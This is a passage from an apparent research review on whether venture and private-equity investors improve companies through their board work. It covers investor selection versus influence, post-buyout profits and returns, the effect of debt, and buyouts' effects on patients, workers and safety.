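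Sørensen used a model of how companies and investors pair off to separate investors' influence from their selection of better start-ups. Which investor a start-up gets depends partly on who else is in the market. If two equally promising start-ups look for money, one in a year with many strong rivals and the other in a year with few, the second is more likely to attract an experienced investor. If start-ups with few strong rivals later go public more often, the investor's influence is the likely reason.

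The method works only if a start-up's rivals for funding affect its success solely through the investor it gets. This is doubtful where the rivals are in the same market, because a start-up that raises money alongside many strong ones may later have to compete with them. The model also depends on assumptions about how investors and companies rank each other.

Fust (2020), in *Clean Energy Innovation and the Influence of Venture Capitalists' Social Capital*, applied Sørensen's model to first financing rounds in California from 2001 to 2019. Fust measured investors by their position in the network of venture firms instead of by their experience, and also found that lead investors had a positive influence. This supports Sørensen's finding with more recent data, but it depends on the same model's assumptions.

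Sørensen's result does not conflict with the airline result, because the two studies make different comparisons. Sørensen compares more experienced investors with less experienced ones. Bernstein and colleagues compare the same investor's effect on the same company before and after a new airline route shortened the journey between them. Neither study measures what a start-up would have lost without a venture investor.

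A venture firm's early success may also lead to more success later. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* that each additional listing among a firm's first ten investments predicts a rate of listings up to 8% higher on its later ones, and that this advantage fades over time. An advantage based on skill at helping companies should last longer. Early success that was partly luck could produce the same pattern if it attracted good founders for a while, which would again be sorting. A firm's past returns are therefore a poor guide to how much its directors contribute.

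### What the director adds

The board view concerns directors, but the studies so far cover investors in general. Ewens and Sosyura (2023), in *Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists*, come closer by studying start-ups after a venture investor on their board died. Those start-ups became more likely to fail, took longer to reach a successful exit and were less likely to list. These effects lasted even after a replacement joined the board.

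The lasting damage to start-ups after a venture partner's death is some of the best evidence that the individual director matters. The death doesn't change the venture firm's stake, its contractual rights or its incentive to watch the company. If only these mattered, the start-up should do about as well as before once the firm sent another competent partner. The damage therefore suggests that the first director knew or did something that the firm could not easily replace.

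But the directors who died may have been most valuable as advocates rather than overseers, persuading other funds to invest and arguing for the company inside their own venture firm. Start-ups that raised money after a director's death attracted a narrower group of investors, while the death had no effect on recruitment or product development. A listed company with ready access to money would have less use for an advocate.

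Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2019) reached a less favourable conclusion about board seats in *Venture Capital Contracts*. They collected data on more than 10,000 first financing rounds from 2002 to 2015 and had usable contract terms for 1,695 to 2,581 of them, depending on the outcome studied. Good investors can demand better terms, so a simple comparison would attribute the effects of investors' quality to the terms. To avoid this, they built a model in which founders and investors meet at random and decide whether to sign or keep looking. Because some of the matching is luck, founders of similar quality end up with different investors and different contracts.

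When founder and investor quality are held constant, giving the investor a board seat lowers the average start-up's chance of success and increases the investor's share of its value. In some deals, including those with the best investors, a seat raises the chance of success instead. The researchers suggest that founders may work less hard when they have less control, and that investors may monitor them too closely. They cite a survey by Gompers and colleagues in which 33% of venture capitalists named the board as an important factor in their failed investments, slightly more than named it as a factor in their successes.

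The investor's share of the equity has a similar effect. A start-up's value is highest when the investor has a 15% stake, but the average investor takes 40%. Counting the other contract terms as well, the average start-up is worth 83% of what it would be under the contract that maximizes its value. Investors still prefer the average deal because, with their preferred rights, they receive nearly half of the less valuable company. That is about 40% of the maximum value, compared with 28% under the value-maximizing contract.

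Founders may nonetheless be wise to accept such terms from a good investor. In this model, when a founder in the top 1% for quality moves from the worst investor who would plausibly sign to the best one, the start-up's value rises by 89% and the value of the founder's share by 33%. A good investor therefore adds a great deal even when the contract is worse for the company, but the formal right to a board seat may do harm when an ordinary investor holds it.

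The results on deaths and on board seats are compatible if directors differ widely. An investor whom a start-up has relied on for years is probably more useful than the average investor at signing. The contract study's negative result is also less certain, because it covers only first rounds and infers the effect of seats from a model, whereas the evidence on deaths comes from real events. Still, the result on seats gives reason to doubt that more investor directors must mean a better company.

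Investors also differ in how much they try to help. *Who are the active investors?* (Bottazzi, Da Rin and Hellmann, 2007) uses hand-collected data on European venture deals. Venture firms whose partners had worked in business did more to recruit managers and directors, helped more with fundraising and had more contact with their companies. Independent venture firms were also more active than those that belonged to a bank, a corporation or a government. The finding on business experience fits the board view, since it concerns the partners' knowledge. The finding on independent firms fits the ownership view if, as is common, their partners keep more of the profit.

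The amount invested also influences who gets a board seat. The Angel Capital Association's *Mitigating The Decline in Angel Board Representation* covers groups of angels, individuals who invest their own money in very young companies. The groups that obtained board seats had typically invested twice as much as those that did not, and angels now sit on fewer boards than they used to. An investor with a small stake may therefore have little chance to become an engaged director, even if it usually takes an active role.

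### Involvement from a distance

If an extra visit helps, investors who stop visiting should be worse off. The pandemic lockdowns of 2020 ended most visits at once. *Invest Local or Remote?*, published in *Management Science*, found that venture capitalists backed more distant start-ups during the lockdowns and continued to do so after economies reopened. The change was greater where internet connections were better, where investors could more easily find out about the company, and where the deal was smaller.

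Alekseeva, Dalla Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *From In-Person To Online*, also found that investors backed more distant companies once they could not meet founders in person. But at the same time, the investors changed their selection criteria and how they shared deals with other investors. The researchers conclude that online contact cannot perfectly replace meeting in person, particularly for gathering soft information.

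A distant investor could share a deal with an investor near the company and leave the visits to them, much as passive investors have always relied on the lead investor. Bernstein and colleagues found hints of this in the airline data, where a new flight seemed to matter less if another investor was already based near the company, although that difference could be due to chance.

These findings mainly concern how investors choose companies, and they don't show whether the distant start-ups did worse afterwards. Investors' willingness to back them suggests that distance is less of an obstacle than it was when Anesta's backers had to change planes in Chicago. Either video calls now do much of what visits used to do, or investors accept less contact in exchange for a wider choice of companies. If the second explanation is right, venture capitalists themselves would be treating selection as more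 important than involvement, as Sørensen estimated it to be.

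## Whether buyouts improve operations, and what boards contribute

Buyout sponsors choose their companies as carefully as venture investors do, so selection is a problem in this research too. Because a sponsor can profit from a company that has not improved, economists compare profit margins, productivity and jobs before and after the buyout. Most of them study whether companies improve under private-equity owners, and few study whether the board is the reason. Even when profits clearly rise, the reason may be that managers work harder because they own shares, or that the sponsor supplied money the company could not raise before.

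### Profits before and after the buyout

The evidence from the 1980s is strongly favourable. Steven Kaplan looked at net cash flow (operating profit minus investment) as a share of sales, and compared buyouts with other companies in the same industries. On that measure the buyouts had gained 45.5% after one year, 72.5% after two and 28.3% after three, according to Guo, Hotchkiss and Song (2008), in *Do Buyouts (Still) Create Value?*

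Those gains may not have lasted. *The Financial Performance of Whole Company LBOs* covers 209 American buyouts made between 1978 and 1989, and uses quarterly Census Bureau data rather than figures the companies chose to publish. Operating performance rose substantially and stayed up for three years, but in the fourth and fifth years it was no longer reliably above its pre-buyout level. The companies still carried heavy debt in those years, which counts against the idea that interest payments alone keep managers careful.

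Guo and colleagues studied a later wave, 192 buyouts of American listed companies between 1990 and 2006, each worth at least $100 million. Only 94 had usable accounts after the buyout. The researchers matched each of these with up to five companies in its industry that had similar profits, recent trends and valuations. At best, the median buyout gained 12.4% in net cash flow relative to sales, far less than in Kaplan's sample. Operating profit as a share of sales fell after the buyouts, but it fell more at the matched companies.

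The gains may be smaller partly because many targets in the 1980s had been doing badly, whereas these companies had kept pace with their industries or beaten them. Sponsors also charge their companies annual fees, which reduce reported profit. The fees averaged $1.5 million, and in one case were $23.9 million. Adding them back noticeably increased cash flow.

The missing accounts are a bigger problem, because the American companies that do publish them after a buyout are probably healthier than the rest. *The evolution of capital structure and operating performance after leveraged buyouts* (Cohn, Mills and Towery, 2013) avoids this problem by using confidential tax returns, which every American corporation must file. Its sample of 317 buyouts between 1995 and 2007 covers about 90% of all American buyouts of listed companies with at least $10 million of assets. Return on sales and return on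 assets were essentially flat from two years before the buyout to three years after it. Relative to similar listed companies, return on sales rose by less than 2%, and the other measures did not improve.

The researchers then looked separately at the 71 companies that had also published accounts for their first two years after the buyout. In the same tax data, these companies' return on sales rose by an average of 9.0% (median 4.1%) relative to companies in the same industry with similar earlier results. If the averages are comparable, the other 246 companies gained roughly nothing on average, since 71 gains of 9.0% are enough to produce an average of 2% across all 317.

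That seriously weakens studies that rely on published accounts. It also largely answers the obvious objection to using tax returns, that companies try to report small profits to the tax authority. If this kept improvements out of tax returns, it should have done so at the 71 companies too, although a company with no outside investors to impress may have more freedom to keep its taxable profit low.

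Companies that lost money before their buyouts recovered afterwards, but so did similar loss-making companies that stayed publicly listed. Businesses tend to do better the year after an unusually bad one, regardless of who owns them.

European results are more encouraging. In *Corporate Governance and Value Creation* (2013), Acharya, Gottschalg and colleagues studied 395 Western European deals that 37 large, established private-equity firms closed between 1991 and 2007. Operating margins rose about 0.4 percentage points a year more than the sector median, according to a summary by Acharya. At that rate, a company with a 15% margin would reach 17% after five years and earn 13% more on the same sales. The researchers found no characteristics of the targets that would have led them to improve anyway, and the gain held whether or not the company made a large acquisition. Cohn and colleagues also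 cite studies of French and Swedish buyouts that found large improvements.

| Study | Buyouts | Measure | Change relative to comparison companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Financial Performance of Whole Company LBOs* | 209 American, 1978–1989 | Operating performance | Substantial gains for three years, then a return to about the starting level |
| Guo and colleagues | 94 American, 1990–2005 | Net cash flow ÷ sales | Median gain of 12.4% at best |
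| Cohn and colleagues | 317 American, 1995–2007 | Return on sales in tax returns | Gain of less than 2% |
| Cohn and colleagues | The 71 of these with published accounts | Return on sales in tax returns | Mean gain of 9.0%, median 4.1% |
| Acharya, Gottschalg and colleagues | 395 Western European, 1991–2007 | Operating margin | About 0.4 points a year |

The European sample consists of big private-equity firms with long track records, while the tax data cover nearly every buyout of a listed company. Both results could be right if leading sponsors improve their companies and the average American sponsor does not.

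The American samples from the 1990s onwards are also limited because buyouts of listed companies make up only a small part of the total. Cohn, Hotchkiss and Towery (2022) found in *Sources of value creation in private equity buyouts of private firms* that sponsors tend to buy private companies that have weak profits, or that have room to grow but already carry a lot of debt and depend on outside finance. These companies grew quickly after the buyout, especially if they bought other businesses. Their profits rose too, though some of the rise at the weakest companies may have been the usual rebound from a bad year.

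For a growing company that is short of money, the sponsor's money may matter more than its directors. The tax returns show that sponsors also put new equity into their larger buyouts. Between 2005 and 2009, they added 8.55% of the deal's value in the first year after the buyout and 2.66% in the second, particularly where companies ran short of cash. A company that copied a sponsor's board would not get this money.

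### Jobs and productivity

Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2022) assembled by far the largest sample, about 9,800 American buyouts from 1980 to 2013. They matched roughly 6,000 of these to Census records on companies and their sites, and compared each target with similar companies that had no private-equity owner.

The effects of buyouts vary widely around the average. Employment fell after buyouts of listed companies and rose after buyouts of private ones. Productivity gains were larger in deals that closed when credit was tight. The effects also varied among private-equity firms. Ownership alone does not easily explain this, since these firms generally hold controlling stakes and borrow heavily. Some firms may have better directors, or may be better at finding companies that can be improved.

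A company's productivity can rise without its people working any better. Suppose a company has two factories with 100 workers each, and one produces £20 million of goods a year while the other produces £10 million. Output per worker is £150,000. If a new owner closes the weaker factory, output per worker rises to £200,000, although nothing has changed at the factory that stays open. Closing it may still be a good decision, and boards do make such decisions, but it is different from teaching managers to run a factory well.

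### Taking a sponsor's return apart

Researchers can also estimate how much of a sponsor's return came from improving the company. The figure most favourable to private equity comes from Acharya and Kehoe's (2008) work, in *Corporate Governance and Value Creation*, on British deals that established firms made between 1996 and 2004. In their study of boards, Acharya and colleagues break down the returns on 66 deals and attribute 74% of the outperformance to better operations and the debt that magnified those gains. The analysis was a joint project of London Business School and McKinsey, Kehoe's firm.

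The 74% depends on how one counts the effect of debt. If a company earns a return *r* on all the money invested in it and pays an interest rate *i* on its debt, its owners' return for one year, leaving tax aside, is

*r + (r − i) × (debt ÷ equity)*

Suppose a fund pays a third of a company's price and borrows the rest at 7%, so that debt is twice equity. If the company earns 12%, which is 5 points above the interest rate, the fund earns 12 + 5 × 2 = 22%. If similar listed companies without debt earn 8%, their shareholders would earn 8 + 1 × 2 = 10% with the same proportion of debt. Borrowing therefore widens the gap between the fund's company and its peers from 4 points to 12.

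The share of the fund's return that came from having a better company depends on which points are counted and what they are divided by. A sceptic could divide only the 4 points by the full 22 and get 18%. An admirer could divide all 12 points by the 14 points by which the fund beat the listed companies and get 86%. The arithmetic is right in both cases. The 74% figure follows the admirer's method.

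| Source of the annual return, 66 British deals | Points | Share of the gain over the market | Share of the whole return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market as a whole | 9.2 | – | 26% |
| Sector doing better than the market | 1.9 | 7% | 5% |
| Effect of debt on market and sector returns | 5.0 | 19% | 14% |
| Company doing better than its sector | 9.0 | 34% | 25% |
| Effect of debt on that outperformance | 10.5 | 40% | 29% |
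| Total | 35.6 | 100% | 100% |

Excluding the effects of debt, the companies' advantage over their sectors accounted for a quarter of the whole return. Acharya, Gottschalg and colleagues repeated the exercise on their 395 deals, but grouped all the effects of debt together. Of an average return of 56.1% a year before fees, 19.8 points, or about a third, came from companies beating their sectors, 27.9 from debt, and the rest from the sectors themselves.

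The figures cannot represent private equity in general, because all 66 deals came from leading firms. The researchers chose successful firms on purpose, to learn what those firms did well. Acharya and colleagues cite a study of nearly 750 American funds in which the median fund returned 5% to 10% less than the S&P 500 after fees, while large, mature buyout firms beat the index by 60% to 80%. Acharya does report that the sampled deals in the later study did no better than the same funds' other deals, so the funds did not supply only their best deals.

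Averaging annual returns also exaggerates quick successes. A deal that doubles a fund's money in one year returns 100%, and one that doubles it in five years returns about 15% a year. The average is over 57%, but an investor would need to find another such deal every year to keep earning that.

Another problem with the benchmark is that "better than the sector" includes the price at which the sponsor sells. Among the 395 deals, the ratio of company price to profit rose by about one, or 16%, more than in the sector. That adds more to the sale price than the 13% of extra profit in the example of a company whose margin goes from 15% to 17%. Acharya and colleagues read a high sale price as a sign that the next owner expects the improvements to last. The larger rise in the ratio could equally reflect a cheap purchase or a well-timed sale, as the selection and transfer view would predict. Listed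 companies are also an imperfect comparison if the buyouts were riskier businesses, since investors normally expect a higher return for more risk.

Later American work suggests a more modest role for operations. Guo, Hotchkiss and Song (2009) measure the return to lenders and owners together, so debt can add to it only by saving tax or changing how managers behave. The median return, adjusted for market returns and risk, was 72.5% measured from the company's value before the buyout and 40.9% measured from the price the sponsor paid. The second figure is lower because part of the gain had gone to the selling shareholders.

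Better operating performance explained 23% of the return on the company's earlier value and 18.5% of the return on the purchase price. Rising valuations across the industry explained another 18% of the return on the earlier value, and tax savings explained 29% of that return at companies the sponsor sold to another private-equity firm. These effects overlap, since debt may both save tax and make managers more careful, so the researchers also estimated them together. In that estimate, industry valuations and tax savings were each as important as operating gains. The tax-return study supports a high figure for tax, because companies' debt relative to their assets was, if anything, slightly higher five years after the buyout than at the end of the first year.

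### When borrowing costs more

All these deals date from before interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Sponsors have not yet sold most of the companies they have bought since then, so the full returns on those deals are unknown. Under the formula above, if the fund in the example pays 10% on its debt instead of 7%, its return falls from 22% to 16%. If the fund owned an ordinary company earning 8%, its return would fall from 10% to 4%, less than the 8% it would have earned without debt.

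The gap between the good company and the ordinary one is 12 points at either interest rate. Higher interest rates therefore do not increase the gain from improving a company, as long as the sponsor borrows as much as before, but they greatly reduce what the sponsor can earn without improving it.

Smit and Volosovych (2013) reach a similar conclusion with a model of the buyout market in which more debt and lower interest rates raise sponsors' returns even if companies' operations stay the same. They tested it on 101 British secondary buyouts (second buyouts of the same company) made between 1999 and 2008. Sponsors earned good returns, evidently because debt was cheap, but operating performance did not improve and on some measures got worse.

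Davis and colleagues, whose data cover several credit cycles, found larger productivity gains after deals struck when credit was tight. When credit tightened after the purchase, gains at formerly listed companies were much smaller. Companies that sponsors bought with cheap debt in 2021 may be in that position. Deals from 2023 have more in common with those struck when credit was tight, because a sponsor that cannot rely on cheap debt has to look for companies it can improve. The parallel is loose, however, because buyouts depend most on the terms lenders offer risky borrowers, which can be generous even when official interest rates are high.

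### How much of this is the board's work

The large studies of profits and jobs record who owns each company, but very few record anything its directors do. Because a buyout changes the owner and the board at once, these studies can hardly separate the effect of the board from the effect of ownership. Some researchers have counted a sponsor's board seats, noted whether it replaced the chief executive or looked up its partners' earlier careers. None of the operating-performance studies covered here records how long directors worked, what they knew or which decisions they changed.

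Gill and Visnjic (2013), in *Performance Benefits of Tight Control*, found that companies owned by private-equity firms improved on several performance ratios relative to similar listed companies, and they attribute the difference to more concentrated ownership. But the purchase that concentrated the ownership also put the sponsor's people on the board, so the two effects are hard to separate. A German study that Zhou cites has the same difficulty. It found that "active" private-equity investments did better than "passive" ones, but it counted an investment as active if the sponsor held a controlling stake, took board seats or replaced a top manager.

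Studies that count board seats reach conflicting results. Among the 94 American buyouts, Guo and colleagues found larger cash-flow gains where debt rose most and where the sponsor replaced the chief executive at the purchase or soon after, as it did in 37% of cases. The size of the managers' stake made no difference. Performance was worse where sponsors held a greater share of the seats. This seems to count against the view that engaged boards improve operations, but sponsors tend to put more of their people on the boards of difficult companies. The researchers controlled for each company's earlier profits but not for problems that only the sponsor had seen. The seat result comes from their 2008 working paper, and their 2009 summary of the later version does not mention it.

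Zhou found the opposite in 262 British secondary buyouts between 2000 and 2010. Companies with a larger share of sponsor directors had better profitability, productivity and sales growth. Board size was unrelated to performance, and independent directors showed no consistent effect. Replacing top managers was associated only with faster sales growth. Where the first owners had held the company for a long time, adding sponsor directors was the only board change associated with better results.

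Secondary buyouts are a useful test because the company usually already had concentrated owners and a good deal of debt. If companies with more sponsor directors still do better, it is less likely that concentrated ownership alone explains the results. But a third of Zhou's companies had no private-equity backing in the second buyout, so a higher share of sponsor directors partly reflects whether the company had a sponsor at all. Some of the studies that Zhou reviews found that secondary buyouts brought no improvement or did worse than first buyouts. Secondary buyouts with more sponsor directors may therefore do better than others even if the typical one is not a success.

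Directors' knowledge may matter more than their number. *Sustaining the Buyout Governance Model* (Jelic, Zhou and Wright, 2018) examined the backgrounds of sponsor directors at 200 secondary buyouts between 2000 and 2015. In a summary of that work, Jelic and colleagues recommend that private-equity firms appoint independent directors with operational skills. Zhou found that companies' sales and employment grew faster if their own executives also sat on the board of an unconnected company. A listed company could do either without changing its owners.

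Evidence on the careers of lead partners is consistent with this. In the 395 European deals, partners who had been consultants or industry managers did better where the plan was to improve the company from within, for example by cutting costs or finding new customers. Former bankers and accountants seemed to do better where the plan depended on buying other companies. A deal's outcome cannot have affected the partner's earlier career, which rules out reverse causation. But private-equity firms decide which partner leads each deal, and may give former bankers the companies that have obvious businesses to buy. The lead partner also helps choose the company and negotiate its price, so a good result may not come from the partner's work on the board.

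Biesinger, Bircan and Ljungqvist (2020), in *Value Creation in Private Equity*, come closest to seeing what sponsors do. They used confidential memos that private-equity firms wrote before investing, and the firms' plans for raising each company's value, to separate the changes that sponsors made from the selection of good companies and from financial engineering. UK Private Capital's *Corporate Governance & Management Practices*, an industry body's review of research, reports that 20% of the plans mention replacing the chief executive, 20% the finance chief and 26% other senior managers. It also reports that returns were higher where managers carried out the plan successfully, and that this depended on the ability of the people at the top.

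The sponsor writes its plan before the results are known, so nobody can rewrite it afterwards to take credit for whatever went well. Luck can still make a plan look well executed, since a target for higher sales is easier to hit in a booming market. The board also shares the work with the sponsor's analysts and consultants, who help write the plan, and with managers, who carry it out. Directors agree the plan, check progress and replace people who cannot deliver it, but no study has yet measured how much of the gain comes from what they do.

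A 2015 study by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, as summarised by UK Private Capital, found that companies with private-equity owners were better managed than most family-owned, state-owned and other private companies. They were particularly good at measuring performance, giving feedback and managing people. But their management practices were similar to those of listed companies.

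That similarity counts against the view that good management requires a controlling owner, because listed companies reach the same standard with scattered shareholders. It also counts against the view that a sponsor's closer oversight improves how a company is run. But listed companies are usually larger and can afford better systems, so companies owned by private equity may still be well managed for their size. They may also have been well run before the buyout. If the comparison is fair, a family company probably has more to gain from a sponsor's habits of measurement and review than a listed company does.

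## Risk, safety and the interests of people other than owners

A board that reviews a company closely tends to improve whatever it reviews. Patients, customers and workers benefit if directors check their safety, or check something that depends on it, such as sales or fines.

### What directors put first

When Acharya and colleagues asked 20 interviewees an open question about boards' main priorities, 90% named value creation for private-equity boards and 25% named it for listed boards. For listed boards it ranked fourth, behind governance, strategy and succession planning. Listed boards scored slightly higher on audit, compliance and risk, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.8 for private-equity boards.

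A gap of 0.4 points among 20 people is small, and the interviewees did not think highly of the practices behind it. They complained that listed boards ticked boxes, followed precedent and tried to avoid conflict with investors. They thought private-equity boards understood operational and financial risks more deeply and were better at managing risk, whereas listed boards merely avoided it. Private-equity boards had simpler procedures, but nearly all had an audit committee, and companies about to list their shares copied listed companies' standards. Private-equity boards had less experience of dealing with unions, the media and pressure groups, according to McKinsey.

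In these answers, "risk" mostly means risk to the company. A factory fire threatens the owner as well as the workers, so directors who understand the factory will try to prevent one whatever they think of the workers. Having too few staff at night in a nursing home may endanger only the residents. The interviews cannot show how private-equity boards handle that kind of risk, but studies of buyouts can show how patients, customers and workers fared afterward.

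### Nursing homes and hospitals

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 4.2 million patients on short stays in American for-profit nursing homes. All were on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 such homes in 128 deals.

About one patient in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving. The researchers compared changes at the acquired homes with changes at other homes nearby and estimated that buyouts raised the death rate by 0.3 percentage points, or three more deaths per thousand patients. But the acquired homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm.

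The researchers therefore used distance as an instrumental variable. Patients prefer a home close to where they live, and living near a private-equity home should affect someone's chance of dying only by making them more likely to go there. They estimated that going to a private-equity home raised the death rate by 11%, or about 18 more deaths per thousand patients.

The large figure therefore depends on the distance method. Two checks support that method: distance was unrelated to how ill patients were on the measures available, and the acquired homes were not already on a worse path before the buyouts. Private-equity firms also choose which homes to buy, a problem the researchers acknowledge they only partly solve, so the estimate may not hold for homes that no firm wanted.

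Changes in staffing are a plausible explanation for the extra deaths. Nursing assistants, who do most of the hands-on care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a buyout. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients. Most of the extra deaths were among lower-risk patients.

The owners' interest payments also more than tripled, while reported profit stayed the same. In the best-known deal, the private-equity firm Carlyle bought the chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion in 2007, with debt covering three quarters of the price. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain had to rent them. A *Washington Post* investigation found that care deteriorated after that sale. The chain could not keep up its rent and interest payments and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

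A study of five nursing home chains in Ohio, which also used distance, found little decline in quality, though it did not look at deaths. Newer work cited by Strömberg and Thomann finds that acquired homes in competitive markets hired more nurses and improved where patients could consult public quality ratings.

The evidence on hospitals also points mostly towards harm. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, compared 51 acquired hospitals with 259 similar ones, using Medicare records of 4.8 million stays between 2009 and 2019. At the acquired hospitals, in-hospital injuries and infections that Medicare considers preventable rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals, or 4.6 more per 10,000 stays. Falls rose by 27.3%, and infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 37.7%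 even though the hospitals placed fewer lines.

Deaths in hospital fell slightly at the acquired hospitals, probably because they were treating slightly younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere. The difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. An extra 4.6 cases per 10,000 stays is about one for every 2,200 stays, so the absolute harm on this measure is small, but it matters as a sign of how well staff were caring for other patients.

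A later study by an overlapping team, published in September 2025, did find more deaths (Miller, *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*). Medicare patients at 49 acquired hospitals had seven more deaths per 10,000 emergency visits than expected from the comparison hospitals, an increase of 13%. The acquired hospitals cut spending on emergency-department salaries by 18% and on intensive-care salaries by 16%. The researchers think the cuts probably caused the additional deaths, which is plausible, but the hospitals made other changes at the same time.

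Private-equity acquisitions may harm some patients whom the acquired hospitals never treat. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) studied births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. After private-equity firms bought 66 hospitals, those hospitals' share of Medicaid births fell by 12% relative to similar hospitals. An acquired hospital's quality figures exclude mothers who gave birth elsewhere, so they would miss any harm to those mothers.

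Results in primary care are more reassuring. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after buyouts of doctors' practices, and modestly fewer emergency visits. Patients did not become healthier or younger according to the records, so the practices do not seem to have achieved these results by selecting easier patients.

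### Restaurants, workplaces and power plants

Outside health care, several studies find that buyouts improved safety. Bernstein and Sheen (2014), in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, collected the results of every surprise health inspection of Florida restaurants from 2002 to 2012. Private-equity firms bought 94 chains with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. In the four years after a buyout, violations at the average restaurant fell by 25% compared with competitors in the same neighbourhood, according to Bernstein (2016). Most of the improvement was in the violations most likely to make people ill, such as keeping food at the wrong temperature.

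Restaurant chains also allow an unusually good check on whether the new owners caused the change, because a chain owns some of its restaurants and licenses others to independent operators, called franchisees, under the same name and menu. The restaurants that the chain owned improved much more than the franchised ones, where the sponsor could give few orders. If the sponsor had merely picked a chain that was already improving, both kinds should have improved equally.

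The average number of employees per restaurant fell slightly, so extra staff do not explain the improvement. Menu prices also fell relative to those of similar dishes at competitors. Violations fell more where the partners who led the deal had worked in the restaurant business, which suggests that their knowledge of how a kitchen should run contributed to the improvement.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, compared the injury logs, which American employers must keep, of 395 workplaces of formerly listed companies with those of workplaces of similar size in the same industries. After the buyouts, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per hundred employees, or 11% to 15% of the earlier rate. At a workplace with 400 employees, that means three or four fewer injuries a year.

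Government inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer violations after buyouts, which makes it less likely that reported injuries fell only because new owners discouraged workers from reporting them. The improvement also didn't come just from closing dangerous sites, since the job cuts were concentrated in workplaces that were already fairly safe. The improvement was smaller where debt rose more, and a much smaller sample of private companies showed no clear change.

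Listed companies can neglect safety too. Cohn and colleagues cite the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at a Texas City refinery owned by BP, a listed company. Investigators found that managers under pressure to cut costs had twice removed the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets. The valve's failure contributed to the accident.

Employees can be worse off after a buyout even if their work is safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, which covers 56,000 Dutch employees, reports no evidence that buyouts damaged their health. But they lost income and jobs after buyouts, and those in poorer health lost far more.

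Buyouts can also reduce pollution. Wu and Bai (2026), in *Private Equity and Gas Emissions*, found that American fossil-fuel power plants emitted 4.2% less carbon dioxide per unit of output after buyouts, mainly because they burned less fuel. Emissions fell further at plants bought by private-equity firms that had committed to environmental goals, partly because those plants controlled emissions better.

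### When safety also pays the owner

These results are easier to reconcile if owners pay for safety when poor safety would cost them money. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and prevents harm worth *H* on average, and a share *b* of that harm would otherwise come back to the company through lost customers, fines, compensation and so on. An owner who cares only about money will pay for the precaution if

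*b × H > c*

Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and prevents £5 million of harm, so that society as a whole gains. If the company would bear 40% of the harm, the precaution saves it £2 million and a good board will approve the spending. If the company would bear only 10%, it saves £500,000 and the same board will refuse. Better information and closer attention help the board calculate this correctly, but they do not change *b*, the share of the harm that the company bears.

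| Setting | Change after buyouts | What poor safety or waste costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 25% fewer hygiene violations after four years | Bad reviews, lost customers, fines and closure |
| Workplaces of formerly listed companies | 11% to 15% fewer injuries | Lost working time, fines and insurance |
| Power plants | 4.2% less carbon dioxide per unit of output | Wasted fuel |
| Nursing homes | 11% more deaths | Little, because most of the revenue does not depend on quality |
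| Hospitals | 25.4% more preventable harm to patients | Lower Medicare payments, probably less than the saving on staff |

Diners can see that a restaurant is dirty and go elsewhere. Bernstein and Sheen found that chains with four more serious violations per inspection scored about a tenth of a star lower on the review site Yelp, and that restaurants with worse inspection results were more likely to close. Nursing-home residents are often frail or confused, tend to go to the nearest home and seldom respond to published ratings. The government pays 75% of the average home's revenue, at fixed daily rates that don't depend on quality.

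Restaurants and nursing homes differ in many other ways, so comparisons within one industry are more convincing. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mostly in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare. Strömberg and Thomann cite research finding that private-equity owners reduced pollution in oil and gas, but that the effect disappeared once regulators stopped rewarding cleaner production.

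Restaurant hygiene improved more under partners who knew the industry, but nursing home quality fell mostly where the buyer specialised in health care. Specialist owners may be better at finding whatever raises profit in their industry, whether cleaner kitchens or fewer nursing assistants. If so, adding experts to a board would not by itself protect the public.

The formula does not explain everything. Medicare already paid hospitals less for poor results on the conditions that became more common, so that penalty was not enough to prevent the increase. Primary care patients cannot easily judge their doctors either, yet Dixit and colleagues found no harm. Once the result is known, it is also easy to explain why safety was or was not profitable.

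Like the research on profits and jobs, these studies measure what happened under a new owner, not how the directors behaved. Of these, only Cohn and colleagues tested whether the board played a part. They found that the fall in injuries was no larger at companies that had replaced the chair, added directors or put the sponsor's own people on the board. If anything, it was smaller where the chief executive had changed.

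However, the number of new directors does not measure what they do. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that after a buyout their companies collected much more information about daily operations, sometimes including safety. At one retailer, Garden Ridge Pottery, a partner from the private-equity firm worked in various hourly-paid jobs around the company to see how it ran, a form of engaged oversight that a list of board members would not show.

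### Why a venture fund may want more risk

Venture funds face a different temptation, because a few very large successes produce most of their profits. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 start-ups. If a start-up grows cautiously, the fund gets back $20 million from it for certain. If the start-up grows as fast as it can, the fund has a one-in-ten chance of getting back $400 million and otherwise gets nothing.

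| Plan | Average return per start-up | Average return for the fund | Chance of getting nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $20 million | $400 million | None |
| Fast | $40 million | $800 million | 12% for the fund, 90% for each founder |

The fund should prefer the fast plan because it can bear nineteen failures if the twentieth company succeeds, whereas a founder has only one company. Society may also want start-ups to take such risks, since some very useful companies come about that way.

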